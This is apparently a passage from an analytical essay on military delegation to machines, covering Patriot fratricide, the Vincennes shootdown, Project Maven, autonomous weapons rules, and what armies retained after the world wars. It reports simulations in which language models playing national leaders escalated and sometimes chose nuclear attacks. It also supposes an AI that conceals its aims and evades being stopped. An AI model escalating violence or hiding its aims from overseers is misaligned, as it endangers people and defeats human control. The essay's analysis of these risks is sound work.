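share of engagements against friendly aircraft = 2 ÷ (2 + 9) = 18 per cent

At the same error rate, an exercise with 500 sorties would have about a 2 per cent chance of at least one mistaken shot, while a campaign with 41,000 would have an 86 per cent chance. The calculation treats sorties as independent and equally risky, which they were not, but it shows why combat can reveal a fault that years of exercises miss.

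Taking control back also carried unusually little risk. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so Hawley thinks the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. There were no more Iraqi missiles to shoot down, but if there had been, commanders might have had to choose whether to risk their pilots or their troops on the ground.

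The Army later added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found in 2017 that training was still too short, soldiers changed jobs before they became really proficient, and similar mistakes continued in tests. He argues that without better-trained crews, a supervised system is in practice fully automatic.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. People made the decision to fire, and the ship's Aegis system had given them largely correct data.

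The *Vincennes* was fighting small Iranian boats when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what happened next. One operator picked up a military IFF signal and announced a possible F-14 fighter. The signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still querying the area around the airport after the airliner had left it. Aegis recorded only a civilian code from Flight 655.

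Aegis also recorded that the airliner was climbing steadily and had reached almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Several of the crew believed it was descending, and one told the captain so in the last half-minute before his decision. Another officer had suggested it might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, had three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of a possible threat to deciding to fire, and much of his attention was on the boats. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

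The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. But an automatic system might still have fired on the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The system would also have detected an aircraft that was heading for the ship and did not answer warnings.

The investigators thought stress had led a key operator to fit the data to the attack he expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment". Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more weight on design. The ship's large screens could not display altitude, and no indicator showed whether an aircraft was climbing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times while fighting a battle. An engineer who had served in the Vietnam War pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s, but his managers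 objected that it would take up space and might overload operators. Ding also says Aegis may have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, though the official investigation found no such mix-up.

Stress and poor displays could both have contributed, since a hard-to-read number is easier to misread under stress. Keeping people in the decision did not protect the passengers. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and misunderstood the information.

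### When combat restrains delegation

Commanders in combat have the strongest reason to restrict a machine when an error hurts their own side and they can both see it and trace it to the machine. The Patriot shootings came close to meeting all three conditions.

| Case | When people saw the error | Own side hurt? | Traced to the machine? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 torpedo, 1941–43 | Over many months | Yes | After a long dispute | Exploder disabled, then repairs |
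| Flight 655, 1988 | Soon afterwards | No | Mostly blamed on people | Better displays, same rules for firing |
| Patriot misses a missile, 1991 | At once | Yes | Yes | More reliance on automatic mode |
| Patriot hits two friendly aircraft, 2003 | Soon afterwards | Yes | In part | Permission to fire withdrawn |
| Minab, 2026 | Within days | No | Disputed | Tighter procedures, more AI checks |

Commanders took away Patriot crews' authority to fire after Patriot missiles killed three coalition airmen. After 290 civilians died on Flight 655, the investigators recommended no change to the rules of engagement. The comparison is imperfect, because the investigators had found that Aegis was not at fault and American ships in the Gulf still faced a real threat. But the difference in response is large enough to suggest that commanders react more strongly when their own people die.

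The type of failure also matters, because a machine that fails to fire gives its owners a reason to repair it or let it fire sooner. In 1991 the Patriot system failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Ding reports that Army investigators traced the failure to a timing error in the software. Specialists had already written a correction, but installing it was not a priority. The error was obvious, hurt the Army's own soldiers and came from the machine, yet the Army relied more on automatic mode after the war. The attack on the *Stark* similarly led to revised rules that told captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Those rules applied to the *Vincennes* a year later.

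An error can be traced to a machine only if someone is willing to examine the machine, and Ding finds that military boards of inquiry tend to avoid the design process because their members don't want to implicate senior procurement officials. After the loss of the F/A-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Blaming the operator can even become an argument for delegating more to machines, since removing the human is one way to prevent human error.

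When targeting software proposes the wrong house in enemy territory, the attacker may not learn of the error, because the people who know who lived there are on the other side of the front. The attacker also loses no soldiers, and may be unable to tell whether the error came from the software, an old file or a hurried officer. Journalists, courts and legislators can impose consequences for such errors, but usually only after they learn about them.

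### Failures that are rare or hard to trace

The number of clear warnings that a force receives is roughly

warnings = uses × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of those traced to the machine

For Patriot in 2003 this gives 41,000 × 1/20,500, or two warnings, if people noticed both errors and traced them to the system. Suppose that targeting software contributes to strikes on 13,000 targets, about as many as American forces struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. If 1 per cent of its proposals are wrong, investigators notice one error in 20, and they trace a fifth of those to the software, the force gets 1.3 warnings from 130 mistaken strikes. The software's error rate is about 200 times Patriot's, but the software produces fewer warnings. The software's rates are hypothetical, since nobody has published the real ones.

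Feedback should therefore work much better for some machines than for others. A drone pilot in Ukraine can often see within seconds that a guidance module has missed a truck, and can stop using it, but may never find out if the module steers into a civilian van after the video link has failed.

Language models that advise commanders could fail even more rarely but do much more damage when they do. Fujimoto and Benz describe war simulations in which five models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks that were hard to predict. These were older models in artificial scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current system would fail in a real headquarters. But a long run of good advice could make officers trust a model as the Army came to trust Patriot after 1991, and the first serious failure might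 come in a nuclear crisis. Fujimoto and Benz warn that inspectors can use physical measurements to check compliance with nuclear treaties but have no equivalent for AI, so nobody could reliably detect such a fault in advance.

A system that deliberately concealed its aims would be even harder to restrain, because a long record without visible errors would not show that it was safe. Someone would also need the power to stop it once the problem was discovered. The Air Force could take Patriot out of the fight with one order because it controlled when the batteries could fire. In the civil and proxy wars that worry Kempkey and colleagues, there may be nobody with that authority.

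## What is delegated between wars and what survives demobilisation

A commander who must decide in combat whether to trust a machine is usually dealing with equipment that other people ordered years earlier. Armed forces decide separately whether to buy such equipment, field it and authorise it to act. Buying includes paying for development. Fielding means giving the equipment to units and training people to use it. Authorising means setting rules for when it may fire or when staff may rely on its proposals. The Navy had bought and fielded the Phalanx gun on the frigate *Stark*, but the crew had not set it to fire by itself. In Iraq in 2003, commanders withdrew Patriot's authority to fire but left the launchers in place.

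A country can buy and field a great deal without a major war. The strongest evidence is Project Maven, which produced the software that proposed targets in Iran.

### Maven before the war with Iran

Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, founded the Maven team on 26 April 2017. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), says the Pentagon needed AI to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". This argument from rivalry did not depend on a war, but the team's first task was to help analysts sort drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, a small war already under way.

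Project Maven's first aims were modest. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, hoped that software that recognised 38 classes of object would let one analyst do the work of two or three. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week into combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Google did much of the early work but declined to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over.

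The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then turned Maven into a targeting system, mostly through exercises. In the first exercise, late in 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite pictures of a training ground and passed its position to a Marine missile unit. The hand-over took 743 minutes. C4ISRNet reported that by August 2024, after at least ten rounds of exercises, it took less than a minute and Central Command was using the system. Neither this speed nor the size of the corps's targeting cell, about 20 people, is evidence of how carefully anyone checked the targets.

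The exercises gave the corps regular feedback, which armies rarely get in peacetime. Probasco describes 90-day development cycles timed to match the exercises. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse in changing weather, they worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. So a force at peace can take a task back from a machine too, if it tests the machine often.

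Maven does not seem to have spread much faster, proportionally, during the war with Iran than before it. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that Palantir won a five-year contract in May 2024 to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. Maven had about 50,000 users by January 2026, the month before the attack on Iran, and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The official who gave these figures credited the war for the growth. But if "thousands" meant fewer than 10,000, the number of users had grown at least fivefold in the 20 months before January, doubling at least every eight or nine months. It then took about eight months to double again. This comparison is rough because the 2024 figure was a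 plan, not a count.

The war with Iran affected Maven's status. In *A Requiem for Defense Innovation*, Kirchhoff (2023) argued that projects like Maven had succeeded without changing how the Pentagon generally buys equipment. In 2024, Probasco found that the corps's version still had no guaranteed long-term funding. In March 2026, within weeks of the attack on Iran, the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal programme of record by the end of the fiscal year.

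The table compares Maven with earlier cases.

| Machine | Bought | Fielded | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | In peacetime | In peacetime | Widened after the attack on the *Stark* |
| Patriot | In peacetime | In peacetime | Widened in the 1991 war, withdrawn in the 2003 war |
| Maven | Mostly before the Iran war | About half its users before the war, half during it | People still approve targets, but commanders bypassed warnings at the start of the war |
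| Ukrainian drone guidance | In wartime | In wartime | In wartime |

In all four cases, people increased or reduced a machine's authority during combat or soon after it. They had bought three of the four machines before the war began. Maven is therefore good evidence that rivalry leads armed forces to prepare for delegation in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that rivalry leads them to stop checking what the machine proposes.

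The United States was not completely at peace in those years, since it was bombing Islamic State and later the Houthis, but neither group could have defeated it. Competition with Russia and China is a more likely reason for the scale of the investment. Cukor had come to the project from a Pentagon group working on how technology could preserve the American lead over both countries.

### A command for autonomous weapons

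On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the American services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up a component command.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that an internal memo of 30 November set the timetable for the command. Officials had until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics, and until the end of the month to consult Congress about new powers to buy equipment. They were to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and the command was to begin operating by 1 October. Creating a command of this kind requires a law, but according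 to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

The career fields may matter more than the headquarters. Rosen argues that a military change lasts only when young officers can win promotion by practising it. If he is right, giving drone specialists a path to senior command will do more to keep autonomous weapons in the force than any single purchase.

The plan contains less delegation than the command's name suggests. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned equipment in quantity, and drones flown by pilots on the ground count as unmanned. The milestones that Vincent lists cover staff, money and legal powers, and none of them changes which weapons may choose a target.

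It is also hard to call this a peacetime decision, because American forces were still fighting Iran when Hegseth announced it and had recently learned how expensive it is to shoot down cheap drones with Patriots.

### Using another country's war as evidence

Poland is a clearer case of a country at peace. It signed a contract for Maven in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). But it borders Ukraine and has been able to watch the war there for almost five years.

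To learn from another country's war, a force has to notice what worked, judge whether it would work in its own conditions, and then change what it buys and teaches. Officers have a respectable reason to do nothing at the second step, because no two wars are the same. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that cheap interceptor drones would work for his own force. If Ukraine's war resembles the one he is preparing for, he puts Ukraine's chance of succeeding with them at 80 per cent if they would also work for him, and 10 per cent if they wouldn't. If the wars are too different, he puts it at 45 per cent either way, so he learns nothing from Ukraine's success about whether the drones would work for him.

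After Ukraine succeeds, a planner who was 80 per cent sure that the wars were alike should put the chance that interceptors would work for him at about 52 per cent. One who was 20 per cent sure should put it at about 25 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how two officers can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree about whether to buy interceptors.

In *The military learning deficit in the West*, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan thinks Western forces mostly reason badly. He argues that they accept lessons that fit their doctrine and explain away the rest, often by calling Ukraine a special case. He also argues that their promotion systems favour managers over officers who question assumptions.

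The best example in Ryan's *The Systemic Learning Disorder in Western Military Institutions* is the interceptor drone. By late 2024 Ukraine had interceptors that cost $1,000 to $5,000 and could defeat about 70 per cent of incoming Shaheds. The first reported Pentagon inquiry about buying them came in March 2026, after the United States had gone to war with Iran and faced Shaheds itself. Ryan puts the delay at more than 18 months, although late 2024 to March 2026 is closer to 16. The United States also missed a simpler lesson about protecting parked aircraft. In 2023 a drone attacked a Russian radar aircraft parked at an airbase in Belarus, and three years later an Iranian attack destroyed an American one parked in the open in Saudi Arabia. Ryan also notes that Australia's defence minister did not commission a study of the war's lessons until three and a half years after the Russian invasion.

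Ryan wants Western forces to change faster, so he has a reason to choose striking failures. The Americans did bring in Merops interceptors within two weeks of attacking Iran. He also reports the clear success of Maven, which went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in its first ten months supporting Ukraine, or about one every six days.

The difference is probably that the Americans working with Maven took part in Ukraine's war without fighting in it. They handled its data every day and could see when the software failed. The officials who might have bought interceptors received briefings, which may have persuaded them as little as reports from the Western Front persuaded most American generals before 1917.

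People can also find support in a war for whatever they already wanted. Kirchhoff saw phones, commercial satellites and cheap drones making a large difference in Ukraine. Eight months into the same war, Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, concluded that the "tech bros" were not helping much and that mass production of serious weapons was what counted. Both had a point, since Ukraine badly needed shells as well as drones. But the war could not settle their argument about what the United States should buy for a possible war with China.

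### Rules made in advance

Peacetime also gives governments time to decide what machines should not do. In the United States the main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. A new weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself generally needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Human-supervised defences for ships and bases are exempt. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent, as the Congressional Research Service's primer explains.

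That waiver limits the directive's effect in a war, when nearly every need is urgent. The reviews also wouldn't cover software like Maven, because a person approves each target it proposes.

The directive is under revision. In June 2026, President Trump told the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He also ordered an update to the directive that month, and the deadline fell in September. The 2023 text applies until a new version replaces it. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions, because people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

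International rules are further away. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the experts need the full two years, they will finish more than four years after guidance modules began to spread in Ukraine.

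The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was about who decided how the military could use Anthropic's model Claude, which was already part of Maven. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person in control. The government refused any restrictions, arguing that the military decides how to use what it buys, within the law, and that a supplier able to influence its model could interfere with operations. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

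The courts have split over the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

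The dispute became public in February 2026, shortly before the attack on Iran, so the Pentagon was insisting on freedom to delegate before it was in a major war. This is better evidence of peacetime pressure than the purchase of Maven, because it concerns permission to delegate, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon used that freedom. Google's withdrawal in 2018 suggests that a company's refusal may only delay a government that can find another supplier.

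### What armies kept after 1918 and 1945

Some decisions that militaries delegate to machines in wartime stay delegated for decades afterwards, while tactics learned in combat can be lost within a few years. A common explanation is that equipment and permanent organisations outlast knowledge of how to fight.

The British Army after 1918 seems to fit. It shrank from about 3.8 million people at the armistice to about 230,000 four years later. The Tank Corps became permanent in 1923, but cooperation between infantry, tanks and artillery, which had worked well at Amiens, declined. The army's chief, Sir George Milne, did not set up the Kirke Committee to review the lessons of the war until 1932. The committee called for more surprise and better cooperation between arms, so that attackers could do more than break into the enemy's front line. Milne's successor circulated a milder version of its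 report. Some historians call this suppression, while others point out that most of the lessons still reached the army.

A late review does not prove that everyone had forgotten. British officers were already debating the war's lessons before it ended, as Gardner (2018), in *Military Lessons of the First World War*, shows. Many concluded that careful coordination had won in 1918 and that tanks should therefore work closely with infantry and artillery. The army had fewer and fewer people who had actually done it, though. The share of veterans left in an army is roughly

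share left = (1 − yearly turnover)^years

If 14 per cent of soldiers leave each year, 12 per cent of the original group remain after 14 years. If 5 per cent of officers leave each year, 49 per cent remain. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest why an army could still have generals who remembered 1918 but hardly any corporals who did, even though platoon tactics depend on corporals.

Automatic fire control did much better after 1945. The US Navy finished the Mark 56 and put it on its ships. In the early 1950s the US Army introduced the Skysweeper, an anti-aircraft gun with its own radar and computer. Bell Laboratories and Western Electric, which had produced the M-9 predictor, went on to develop Nike, a missile system that began guarding American cities in 1954. Its radars tracked both the bomber and the missile, and a computer steered the missile towards the bomber.

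The methods survived because companies, engineers and books carried them into new weapons. Permanent organisations played a smaller part than one might expect. The MIT laboratory that designed the SCR-584 radar closed at the end of 1945, although its staff published their work in 28 volumes, and Britain disbanded its Anti-Aircraft Command in 1955.

Britain and the United States also faced different threats, which alone might explain why Britain let its knowledge decline and the United States kept investing. In the 1920s Britain told its armed forces to assume that there would be no great war for ten years, while the United States after 1945 soon feared Soviet bombers with nuclear weapons. But the same contrast appears within each country. In 1927 the Royal Navy's new battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney* entered service with an improved mechanical computer for aiming their guns, under the same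 government assumption that held back the army. In July 1950, while American engineers were improving fire control, the first American infantry to fight in Korea were poorly prepared and North Korean tanks drove through them. Those soldiers also had outdated anti-tank rockets, which suggests that old equipment can harm an army as much as forgotten tactics.

Germany is the hardest case for the explanation, because it kept its tactics after losing its equipment. The Treaty of Versailles banned it from having tanks, aircraft and heavy artillery, abolished its General Staff and limited the army to 100,000 long-service volunteers. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, brought former General Staff officers into the new officer corps and set up 57 committees to study the war. France had won and had more equipment, but it shortened conscription until, after 1928, soldiers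 served only a year. Its officers doubted that such inexperienced men could carry out complicated attacks, so they settled on tightly controlled battles dominated by artillery.

Tactical knowledge can therefore last in peacetime if an army keeps experienced people, writes down what they know and makes others practise it. Automatic equipment needs less of this effort, because it does its part of the job even when a new crew has learned only the controls.

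Delegation that continues after a war is also a concern because gunners who no longer aim by hand lose the skill, which makes taking the task back harder every year. An army can also lose its experience of how the machine fails, as the US Army found with its Patriot crews after 1991. When the war in Ukraine ends, the Ukrainian army could keep its target-finding software but demobilise the pilots who know when not to trust it.
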